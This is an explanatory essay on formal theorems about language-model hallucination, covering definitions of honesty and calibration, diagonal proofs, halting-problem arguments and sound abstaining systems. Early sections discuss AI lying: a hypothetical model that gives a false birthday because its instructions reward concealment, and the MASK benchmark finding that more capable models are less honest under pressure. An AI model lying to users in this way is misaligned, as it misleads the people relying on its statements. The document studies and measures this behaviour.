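# What formal impossibility results about hallucination imply for building honest AI

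## Hallucination, calibration and honesty defined

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is often correct but sometimes contains plausible false statements, commonly called hallucinations. Since 2023 computer scientists have proved a series of theorems about hallucination. Some of the papers are named for their conclusions, including Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Suzuki, He and colleagues' *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cites an online encyclopedia and a journalist who treat inevitable hallucination as a fundamental limit of the technology. The mathematics is sound, but its implications for building an honest model depend on what each paper means by "hallucinate", "calibrated" and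 "must", which varies between papers.

### One question, four answers

Take the question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" and suppose that the right answer is 1 April. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "1 April", which is also the date it gives whenever anyone asks.
- "4 January", because every record in its training text had the day and month swapped. This is an innocent error.
- "4 January", although it gives 1 April when asked neutrally, because its instructions reward hiding the real date. This is a lie.
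- "I don't know."

The error and the lie use the same words, so telling them apart requires knowing what the model believes as well as what it wrote. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds its test on this point. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it, and inaccuracy as a false belief. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) had already written the distinctions as implications. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and "undeluded" if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but one that is only honest may not be, as the swapped date shows.

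Measured accuracy and honesty can also trend in opposite directions. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (a correlation of −0.60).

A system abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know." Evans and colleagues note that a system that has no beliefs and never states anything is trivially truthful, honest and undeluded, so these properties are worth little unless the system is also required to answer questions. A system's coverage is the share of questions to which it gives a definite answer.

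All this assumes that a model has beliefs and that somebody can identify them. As a working test, Ren and colleagues treat an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive, and answers consistently when asked again. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

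Real hallucinations are often messier than the four tidy replies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A model that gives three dates in three tries has no settled belief about any of them, so these replies are neither innocent errors nor lies in the strict sense. They are guesses in the form of answers. For this reason honesty here will mean stating only what one believes, with no more confidence than one has. A bare "15 June" from a system with no idea fails that standard, and "I don't know" meets it. (Usage varies: Kalai and Vempala treat truthfulness and honesty as one thing, and allow the word "lie" for any statement that disagrees with the training data.)

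### What a language model is

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

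A language model can both score existing text and generate new text one token at a time, but these are different tasks. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that composes such sentences from scratch will produce mostly falsehoods, since almost no combination of person, food, place and day ever happened.

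Training has two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by fitting the distribution to a body of text, minimising the average of −log P(x) over texts x from that body. This average is large when the model gives low probability to text that occurs, so pretraining rewards predicting the text well, whether or not the text is true. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, through methods such as reinforcement learning on human ratings of its replies. It can change how often the model abstains, and it can make the model fit the original text less well.

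Most base models give every string a nonzero probability, so they have a tiny chance of producing any given falsehood. Kalai and Vempala note this but set it aside, because the interesting quantity is the rate at which models hallucinate.

Papers in the computability tradition treat a model more simply, as a function that takes a question and returns one fixed reply. They require the function to be computable, meaning that some algorithm halts on every input and returns the function's value. Every real model with its randomness switched off fits this description.

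### Three formal meanings of hallucination

The everyday definition, a plausible false statement, is too loose for a proof, and each group of authors replaced it with something narrower.

Xu and colleagues start from a ground truth function f, which assigns to each input string its single correct output. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from f. The definition ignores whether the output is plausible, and one mismatch among infinitely many inputs is enough. Read literally, it also counts a correct answer in different words as a hallucination. Bowen Xu, who is not part of that group, objects to this in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), and also argues that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. Suzuki and colleagues fix the wording problem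 by replacing the single correct output with a set of acceptable ones. The set can include replies such as "this can be neither proved nor disproved" where they are appropriate, though whether an abstention is acceptable still depends on which outputs one includes.

Kalai and colleagues stay closest to ordinary usage. They divide all plausible strings into errors and valid strings, which include "I don't know". The error rate is the probability that the model outputs an error, and hallucinations are errors that are plausible falsehoods.

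The remaining meaning does not refer directly to truth. Kalai and Vempala model the source of the training documents as a probability distribution. Statements in its support, meaning those it produces with probability above zero, are facts, and all other plausible statements are hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that for a model trained on text drawn from Wikipedia, a statement is a fact if it appears in Wikipedia and otherwise a hallucination. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, apply the same idea to an infinite set of valid strings, which they call the target language. Their standard is much stricter, because a trained model fails if it can produce even one string outside the language, however rarely.

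| Meaning of hallucination | Used by | What the authors count | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output differs from the ground truth function | Xu and colleagues | Whether a mismatch exists, or infinitely many do | A mismatch, unless it is the designated answer |
| Plausible falsehood | Kalai and colleagues | Share of the model's output | Valid |
| Outside the support of the source | Kalai and Vempala | Share of the model's output | Harmless, since it asserts no fact of the relevant kind |
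| Outside the support of the source | Kalavasis and colleagues | Whether the model can ever produce such a string | Harmless if it belongs to the language |

A theorem that holds under one definition of hallucination can fail under another. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed database of questions and answers plus a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, so its hallucination rate in their sense is zero. Measured against a ground truth function that has a definite answer for every input, the same program is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Definitions also disagree when a source is full of conspiracy theories, because repeating one is a plausible falsehood but lies inside the source's support. The statistical papers remove this second disagreement by assuming that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model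 and so makes their lower bounds more convincing. Nothing similar removes the first. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes the practical problem that if someone reports that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40%, it is hard to know what they measured.

The support-based papers also use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next statement drawn from the source is one the training data did not contain. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it. Their method divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, called "monofacts" or "singletons", by the number of samples. Suppose ten birthday notices mention Einstein six times, a local mayor twice and two other people once each. The estimate is 2/10, so about one future notice in five should concern somebody new.

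The breadth requirement rules out models that avoid hallucination by saying almost nothing. Kalavasis and colleagues observe that a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. In their definition, a model has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string it has not yet seen approaches 1 as the training data grows.

### Two kinds of calibration

Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on thirty of them. If the forecaster's other percentages match how often it rains too, the forecaster has confidence calibration, which means that stated confidence agrees with how often the forecaster is right. Calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful, because someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

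Suppose a program writes imitation entries for a weather diary. Rain appears in 30% of its entries, the same share as in real diaries. The program has distribution calibration, which means it produces each kind of statement as often as that kind occurs in the source of its training text. But its entries are assertions, and every one of them could be false, whereas the forecaster never asserted that it would rain.

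Kalai and Vempala define the distributional kind exactly. Group together all statements to which the model gives the same probability z. The model is calibrated if, in every group, the average probability under the source is also z. A small invented case shows how weak this is:

| Statement | Probability in the source | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
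| D | 0 | 0.2 |

A and B average 0.3 in the source, and C and D average 0.2, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet B and D never occur in the source, and the model produces one or the other half the time, so its hallucination rate is 50%. In their bounds, miscalibration is the distance between the model's distribution and the source distribution after this averaging within groups. Kalai and colleagues later use an even weaker condition, which compares the model with the source at a single probability threshold.

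Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, sort the many uses of "calibration" by what is matched to what. Confidence is matched to correctness, while a distribution over outputs is matched to some reference distribution. The two are easy to confuse, partly because papers put them close together. For example, both Kalai papers reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and worse after it. The chart concerns confidence on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala warn in the caption that this is not the calibration they study.

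The two are linked in base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, merged those with the same meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, so when 70% of samples agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering both broke this calibration. But even a calibrated model can make mostly false statements. If a base model spreads its samples evenly over all 365 dates for an unknown birthday, its confidence of 1 in 365 in each date is exactly right, yet 364 of every 365 dates it prints are false. Confidence calibration prevents false statements only if the system uses the confidence, for example by reporting it or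 abstaining when it is low.

### Reading the order of the quantifiers

Impossibility theorems rely heavily on the phrases "for every" and "there is", and the order of these phrases changes what a theorem means. If an examiner can read a student's answers before setting the exam, then for every student there is an exam that the student will fail. It doesn't follow that anyone will fail a particular exam.

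The most general theorem of Xu and colleagues is that for every computable model there is a computable ground truth function on which it errs, and the function may differ from model to model. One of Bowen Xu's complaints is that an adversarial world can always make a model wrong. Suzuki and colleagues prove the stronger statement that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers on which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. The proof shows only that such an assignment exists, not that it matches the world we live in.

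"Infinitely many" is also weaker than it sounds. Infinitely many whole numbers are larger than 20, but if a number is picked at random so that 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, 3 has probability 1/8, and so on, the chance that it is larger than 20 is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues use a similar example to explain how a model can err on infinitely many questions but almost never on one that somebody asks.

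None of the results quite shows that every model errs often in our world, which is a conclusion that would worry a developer much more. Kalai and Vempala come closer than the computability theorems because they bound a rate, and their bound holds for every training algorithm with high probability over a family of possible worlds, not just in one hand-picked world. But the bound is roughly the share of facts seen once minus the model's miscalibration, so it doesn't constrain a model that departs far enough from distribution calibration.

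## The proof that every computable model errs somewhere

Xu and colleagues prove their theorems with an argument that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that no list of real numbers is complete. Cantor took an arbitrary list and wrote down a new number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new number differs from every entry, so it can't be on the list. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the altered digits lie on the diagonal when the list is written as a table. With models in place of numbers and answers in place of digits, the same argument produces a world in which every model on a given list is sometimes wrong.

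### The formal world

The "formal world" of a ground truth function f is the set of all pairs (s, f(s)) of an input string and its correct answer. The model starts untrained and receives a stream of these pairs. The training procedure updates it after each pair, and at some point training stops and the model goes into use.

This setup favors the model. The examples contain no errors, and the model can train on any finite number of them for any finite time. Xu and colleagues allow any architecture and learning method, as long as an algorithm can carry out the training and the model is computable in every state. The model can also make mistakes early on, as long as it eventually reaches a state that agrees with f everywhere. They ask whether any fixed procedure can achieve this for every f.

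### Three models and three questions

Suppose three models answer the same three yes/no questions:

| | Is a shark a fish? | Is 7 a prime number? | Is Paris in France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 1 | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | no |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model 0's answer was that a shark is a fish, so in the constructed world it isn't one. Model 1 is wrong about 7 for the same reason, and Model 2 about Paris. A fourth model that answers every question correctly in the real world would also err in the constructed one, because the construction would make its answer to a fourth question false.

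The general proof (Theorem 1) does this for infinite lists of models and questions. It puts every training state of every model into one list, which begins with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one example, and model 2 untrained. The proof then defines the correct answer to question k as any string other than the one entry k gives. Entry k therefore gets question k wrong, so every model hallucinates at every stage of its training.

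The function f also has to be computable, and it is if some program can generate the list of models. That program can then be extended to find the correct answer to question 5,000 by generating the list up to entry 5,000, running that model on the question and changing its output. Computer scientists call a set that a program can list this way computably enumerable. All models whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input fit on such a list, and according to Xu and colleagues, that includes every existing language model.

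### From one error to infinitely many

Theorem 2 strengthens the construction to guarantee many errors per model instead of one. The correct answer to question k must now differ from the answers of all entries from 0 to k. If the first three entries place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, Paris and Lyon, the correct answer could be "Rome". Entry 0 is then wrong on every question, entry 1 on every question from the second onwards, and entry 5,000 on every question except possibly the first 5,000.

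This version needs open-ended answers because, if one model answers yes and another answers no, neither answer to a yes/no question contradicts both. For such questions, the construction has to contradict one model at a time. It goes through model 0, then models 0 and 1, then models 0, 1 and 2, and so on, using a new question each time, so it returns to every model infinitely often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) attempts a yes/no version, but its proof fails as printed. Its rule for choosing which model to contradict on question k is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is chosen only once. Replacing that rule with the order described above repairs the proof.

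The world of Theorem 2 is very different from ours. In it, a model near the top of the list gets almost everything wrong, including things that real models routinely get right.

### One model at a time

Theorem 3 covers every computable model, however slow. No program can generate a list of exactly those programs that always halt. If one could, the diagonal function f would be computable, so f would be on the list and would have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the construction to a single model and its training states instead of to all models at once, so the ground truth depends on the model. Suzuki and colleagues use a single assignment on which every computable model errs, but no program can compute that assignment.

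A further theorem, adapted from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning, makes the trick easier to see. Suppose a model has learned how ten songs rank against each other, and somebody asks it whether song 12 ranks below song 11, both of them new to it. Whatever the model answers, the proof defines the ranking so that the opposite is correct. Both songs then join the training data, and the next question concerns songs 13 and 14. The model is wrong every time, and the resulting ranking is computable.

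The training data contains nothing relevant to these questions, so the model has to guess, and the correct answer is set only after it does. The sensible reply is "unknown", which counts as an error under the theorem. Xu and colleagues were more lenient in their own experiment on orderings. When a test involved strings that weren't in the examples, a model could also pass by answering "unknown" throughout.

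As a corollary, Theorem 3 also applies to a model that reviews its own answers, because that model is still computable. Prompting a model to reason step by step or verify its work can reduce errors, but it can't guarantee their absence for every ground truth function.

### The listing experiments, then and now

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models to list all strings of a given length made from the letters a and b. They told the models to answer directly and not to write a script. A model passed if at least one of three attempts contained all the right strings and no wrong ones. Llama 2 passed for strings of up to two letters, Llama 3 up to three, GPT-3.5 up to five, and two versions of GPT-4 up to six. All five models failed at seven letters, where the correct answer has 128 strings.

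The paper presents these failures as confirming its theory, since the list doubles in length with every added letter and a polynomial-time model can't keep up. This is true for long enough strings, but it is equally true of a person, because writing out 2ⁿ strings takes at least 2ⁿ steps. At seven letters the whole answer is 896 characters long, and the smallest of the models could handle 4,096 tokens, so the models failed for some other reason well before the theoretical limit. The limit also doesn't explain another test, in which all five models failed to give the fifth character of a 256-character string, a task the theory allows a model to learn perfectly.

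Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base a similar argument on running time. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, does about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the size of its internal vectors. Listing every string of length k takes exponentially many steps, so they argue that the model must fail when k is large. But a model repeats its computation for every token it writes, so its total work grows with the length of its answer. They doubt that the long reasoning of newer models helps, because each step is still the same limited operation and the token budget is too small. The budget does limit the model, but the limit on each step matters much less when the model can take many steps.

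Later work supports a more ordinary explanation. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier tokens, build up over a long task until the model produces a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, fitted most of the results well, with accuracy near 100% on short tasks and falling on longer ones. The formula failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects. If they are right, these errors come from noise, and a less noisy model could handle longer tasks.

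Newer models still have difficulty tracking many cases by hand. In the logic benchmark *HyperLogic* (2026), missing or extra cases made up 50% to 64% of each model's errors, and for most models errors rose with the number of cases. On the graph problems in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), however, models did best on enumeration, and GPT-5-mini still scored 0.77 at a size where it scored below 0.4 on other kinds of task.

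Much of the difficulty disappears when a model can write code, which the 2024 prompt ruled out. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* (2026) reports 54% accuracy at binary counting with a plain prompt and 100% when the model wrote a program. A remedy other than code has worked on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which Sikka and Sikka cite as a case where reasoning models fail. The puzzle needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, and single models used to fail beyond five or six disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps of the puzzle without a mistake.

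### Halting and Gödel

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the broader claim that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting training data to checking the finished answer, has a nonzero probability of hallucination that no engineering can remove. They rely mainly on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this correctly in every case.

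They reason that transformers can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can always predict whether a transformer will stop. They conclude that a model can't predict its own output and can therefore generate anything, including falsehoods. The last step doesn't follow, because a program that prints "I don't know" and stops will never print anything else, even though no algorithm can predict the behavior of every program. Real models also stop, either at a special token or after a fixed number of steps, so anyone can find the output of a model with its randomness switched off by running it.

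Banerjee and colleagues' argument about retrieving facts has the same flaw. No algorithm can decide, for every machine and every string, whether the machine accepts that string and no other. They infer from this that a language model can't reliably find a fact in its data. But an ordinary dictionary program finds every entry it contains without solving a problem about all possible machines. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with their conclusion, but takes their argument about checking facts afterwards to be that exhaustive fact-checking in real time is impossible in practice. That claim is much weaker than the one in Banerjee and colleagues' title.

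Banerjee and colleagues bring in Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem through a sentence that a model might produce: "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database". They count the sentence as a hallucination if it is false, but also if it is true, because the training data can't verify it. But a true statement is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word, and this one is true of any finite dataset. Gödel's theorem is also odd support for their conclusion. Under the theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, which is more like abstaining than asserting something false.

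Their one demonstration is a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence preceded by a countdown of the words remaining, extended backwards for as long as mathematically possible. A complete answer would need an infinitely long countdown. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models they tried all gave finite answers and followed the instructions badly. No person could have complied either, and the right response would have been to point out that the task was impossible.

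Unlike the diagonal table, the halting problem supplies a ground truth that nobody built to defeat a particular model. Mohsin and colleagues give a clean proof that any computable model that answers yes or no to every halting question must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong on only finitely many questions, somebody could store the right answers to those in a table, consult the table first and use the model for everything else. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

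Xu and colleagues list similar problems for models with limited time. One is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. If P ≠ NP (roughly, if some problems are harder to solve than to check), every polynomial-time model that always answers yes or no gets some formulas wrong. These cases are more convincing than the constructed truths, but they still require the model to answer every question. If a model may abstain, undecidable questions still limit its coverage (how many questions it answers).

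### From the formal world to the real one

The weakest step in Xu and colleagues' paper is the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable in practice because "the formal world is a part of the real world". Theorem 3 gives no reason to think that anyone will ever ask about the function on which a given model errs. In the table above, making every model wrong required a ground truth in which Paris is not in France.

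The conclusion holds if a model has to handle any computable function and learns about it only from examples. The paper states that the guarantee covers models "trained only with input-output pairs" and used as general problem solvers. It acknowledges that Theorem 3 doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the ground truth in other ways, such as through a search engine or a code interpreter.

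Their appendix also contains a positive theorem that people quote less often. For any computably enumerable set of ground truth functions, there is a model that can learn each of them perfectly from finitely many examples. One way to do it is to go through the list and always use the first function that agrees with every example so far. Enough examples will eliminate each wrong candidate that comes before the right one. So the impossibility comes from demanding success on *all* computable functions, and it disappears for, say, all functions that a computer can work out in polynomial time. (The method would be hopelessly slow, but the impossibility theorem ignores speed too.)

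Abstention causes a more basic problem. Suzuki and colleagues introduced sets of acceptable answers. If "I don't know" is in the set for every question, then a model that always gives this reply is computable and never errs in any such world, even without training. The diagonal proof fails because it has to choose a truth that makes the model's answer wrong, and no such truth exists for this model.

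Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their practical conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. For any such answer, there is a formal world in which it is wrong. This is a fair warning against guessing how two unknown songs rank, but for a calculator that answers 17 × 24, it means only that one can define a function whose correct output for that input isn't 408. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) reasonably concludes that the substantive question is how much coverage a system can have without ever being wrong.

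### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Even for models that must always answer, the theorems don't establish how often errors occur. Infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability, just as the whole numbers above 20 can under some distributions. The infinity of errors therefore doesn't by itself support Mohsin and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki and colleagues turned this point about probability into a theorem. They assume that users' questions are drawn from some probability distribution and define the hallucination probability as the chance that the model's reply to such a question is unacceptable.

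Their theorem states that there is a training method that pushes this probability below any chosen level, with as high a chance of success as one likes, given enough data. It works for every distribution of questions and every assignment of acceptable answers, computable or not, so long as each question has at least one. The conditions concern the data:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
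- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (The authors say that it would be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.)
- To know in advance how much data is enough, one needs a guarantee about length, such as "at least 99.6% of questions have ten characters or fewer". Without one the error probability still falls towards zero, but no amount of data fixed beforehand is sure to be enough.

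The proof uses a very simple training method called the Rote Memorizer. It memorizes every question in the training data along with its answer, and replies to any other question with an empty string. The paper doesn't recommend this method. The proof only has to show that, with enough data, the memorizer will probably have seen nearly everything people ask.

Suppose that the alphabet has *a* characters and that at most a share *t* of questions is longer than *n* characters. Write A for aⁿ⁺¹, which is larger than the number of possible questions of up to n characters. With more than

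(A / t) · ln(A / 2t)

training examples, the hallucination probability is below 2t, with a probability of at least 1 − 2t.

With a two-letter alphabet and 0.4% of questions longer than ten letters, A is 2¹¹ = 2,048, and the formula gives 512,000 × 12.45, or about 6.4 million examples. With that much data, the memorizer has at least a 99.2% chance of failing on fewer than 0.8% of users' questions. Its training data still contains almost none of the infinitely many longer strings, and it fails on all those missing, so both theorems hold for it.

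For ordinary language written with 26 letters and a space, where 99.6% of questions fit into 50 characters, the same formula gives about 4 × 10⁷⁷ examples, far more than the trillions of tokens in real training sets. A better training method would not solve the problem in general. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with too little data, every training method has an average error of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions. The amount of data below which this holds also grows exponentially with question length. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, learning one does not help a model predict another.

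The other conditions are also hard to meet. Training text contains errors, people ask about events that happened after training ended, and the correct answer to "Who is the president?" changes.

The authors don't claim that anybody could collect such data. They wanted to refute only the inference from the diagonal argument to the errors that people see in practice, and they succeed. The diagonal argument is equally compatible with a model that errs once in a billion questions, so when a chatbot invents a birthday, the explanation has to lie in its data or its algorithms. But it doesn't follow that developers can get the error rate that low with data that exist. That depends partly on how far a model can generalize from regularities in language and the world, about which the theorem assumes nothing. It also depends on facts with no regularity to exploit, such as birthdays, where statistical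 lower bounds apply.

Under the paper's assumptions, every answer the Rote Memorizer has stored is acceptable, so all of its "hallucinations" are blank replies to questions it hasn't seen. If a blank counts as abstaining, the memorizer never states a falsehood, whether it has seen ten examples or 10⁷⁷. The extra data only increase the share of questions it can answer.

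## Abstaining on questions no algorithm can settle

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Takuma Imamura proves a limit on the coverage of systems that may abstain on yes/no questions but must never answer one wrongly. The result follows quickly from decades-old theorems in logic, and Imamura claims no new mathematics.

### Soundness and coverage

Imamura treats a system as a function that takes a question and returns Yes, No or Abstain, always in finite time. The system is sound if every Yes and every No it gives is correct, so abstaining never makes it unsound. It covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to every question in the set.

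Imamura's theorem concerns sets of questions that no computable system can answer in full without error. It doesn't apply to questions such as "Is 91 a prime number?", because an ordinary program can answer all of them correctly.

### Two sets that no program can separate

Suppose two sets have no members in common. A program separates them if it always halts, outputs Yes for every member of one set, and outputs No for every member of the other. It may output either for anything else. For example, a program that tests whether a number is even separates the multiples of four from the odd numbers. It outputs Yes for 6, which is allowed because 6 is in neither set. Two sets are computably inseparable if no program separates them.

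The simplest example concerns what programs do when they receive their own text as input. Some eventually print Yes and stop (yes-printers), some eventually print No and stop (no-printers), and the rest do something else, such as running forever.

Suppose a program called Sorter separates the yes-printers from the no-printers. Then we can write another program, Contrary, that runs Sorter on any text it receives and prints the opposite of Sorter's answer. When Contrary receives its own text, it halts, because Sorter always halts. If it prints Yes, it is a yes-printer, so Sorter must have returned Yes for it, and Contrary must have printed No. If it prints No, the same reasoning shows that it printed Yes. Both cases are contradictory, so Sorter can't exist.

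Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* calls Sorter's task the consistent guessing problem. The task is less demanding than the halting problem because Sorter may give any answer about a program that runs forever. An Alignment Forum post, *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proves that it is strictly easier, since a program that could consult a solver for consistent guessing still couldn't reliably solve the halting problem.

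### From wrong answers to missing ones

We can ask an abstaining system, about any program, "Does this program print Yes when it reads its own text?" If the system is computable, always responds and is never wrong, it must abstain on some programs that do print Yes or No. If it answered for all of them, replacing its remaining abstentions with No would produce a system that always halts, says Yes to every yes-printer and says No to every no-printer. That system would be a Sorter, which is impossible. This result is the simplest case of Imamura's theorem.

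Anyone who has the system's source code can construct such a program by changing Contrary so that it runs the abstaining system, prints the opposite of any definite answer, and prints Yes if the system abstains. When the question is about Contrary, a Yes or a No from the system would be wrong. A sound system therefore abstains, and Contrary prints Yes. People can find the right answer by running Contrary until it stops, but the system can't give it. Its developer could store the missing answer in a table, but the amended system is a new program and must abstain on a new version of Contrary. No finite table is enough, so the system abstains on infinitely many yes-printers and no-printers.

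This is the diagonal argument again. Against a system that may abstain, it produces a missing answer instead of an error.

### Sentences that a theory proves or refutes

The same limit applies to mathematics. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. It proves some sentences and refutes others by proving their negations. If it is consistent, it also leaves some sentences undecided.

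A step-by-step record of a program's run can serve as a proof in Peano arithmetic that the program prints Yes, or as a refutation of that claim if it prints No. A program that separated the provable sentences from the refutable ones could therefore do Sorter's job. So these two sets are also inseparable, and no system that always responds can say Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one.

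A sound system with useful coverage is still easy to write. It goes through possible proofs in order of length and checks each one mechanically. It outputs Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence, No if it finds a refutation, and "I don't know" if it finds neither within a fixed number of steps. This step-limited prover never gives a wrong answer as long as its axioms are true. Consistency alone is not enough because, as Aaronson explains, a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

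Raising the step limit can only add answers. Every provable sentence has a finite proof, so the prover will find it if the limit is high enough, but no single limit is high enough for all sentences. Raising the limit for longer sentences, say to 2ⁿ steps for a sentence of n characters, doesn't solve this, and neither does any other rule that a program can calculate. If such a rule always gave the prover enough steps, the prover would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. So some fairly short sentences must have extremely long shortest proofs, and no computable formula gives an upper limit on how long.

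### Letting the program run forever

One way around this is to remove the step limit. The prover then answers every provable and every refutable sentence correctly, and runs forever on the rest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only systems that always respond. But the user never gets an "I don't know." If the prover has run for a week without answering, it might answer tomorrow or never, and no program can tell which in every case.

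Imamura also shows that even programs that may run forever fail on some other pairs of sets. The proof uses a machine with an oracle, a device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. Such a machine could detect when the silent program would run forever and print "Abstain" instead, so it would always respond. But the argument against Sorter also applies to machines with an oracle, and shows that some pairs of sets are inseparable even for them.

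Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) find that a time limit is also necessary for some basic optimisation problems in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. In their example, a patient receives chemotherapy at two dosage rates and needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. The answer is to use only the faster rate, or any division of the time if the rates are equal. This becomes difficult when the question describes each rate by a program that prints better and better approximations. If both programs keep printing 0.5000…, no finite amount of output shows whether the rates are equal or differ at some later digit.

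There is provably a system that takes such a question and a number of minutes, and either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know." Given enough minutes, it answers every question that has a single correct answer. The number of minutes has to be part of the input because no algorithm can work out for every question whether the system would eventually answer it.

Their further conclusion, that an artificial general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'", is too strong. Their theorem rules out a checker that has better than even odds of being right on every possible input. A checker could fail on contrived inputs and still correctly judge 95% of the answers people ask it to check.

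### How coverage grows in practice

The online collaboration bbchallenge has spent years building sound abstaining programs. It tries to determine which very small Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer, halt when started on a blank tape. Its programs return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. No program can decide whether every machine halts, so the contributors wrote many specialised programs, each suited to a large family of machines.

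*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach settled every machine with five states and two symbols. There are about 16.7 trillion of these, or 181,385,789 once redundant ones are removed. The programs settled all but 13, for which contributors wrote individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so simulation alone would never have settled it. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

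Full coverage was possible because the family is finite. For any finite set of questions, some table contains all the right answers, and a program that looks them up is sound and covers the whole set. The theorem rules out only a single program that does this for machines of every size. Finding the right table for a given size is a separate problem and can be very hard. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, are too weak to settle the question for every machine with 748 states.

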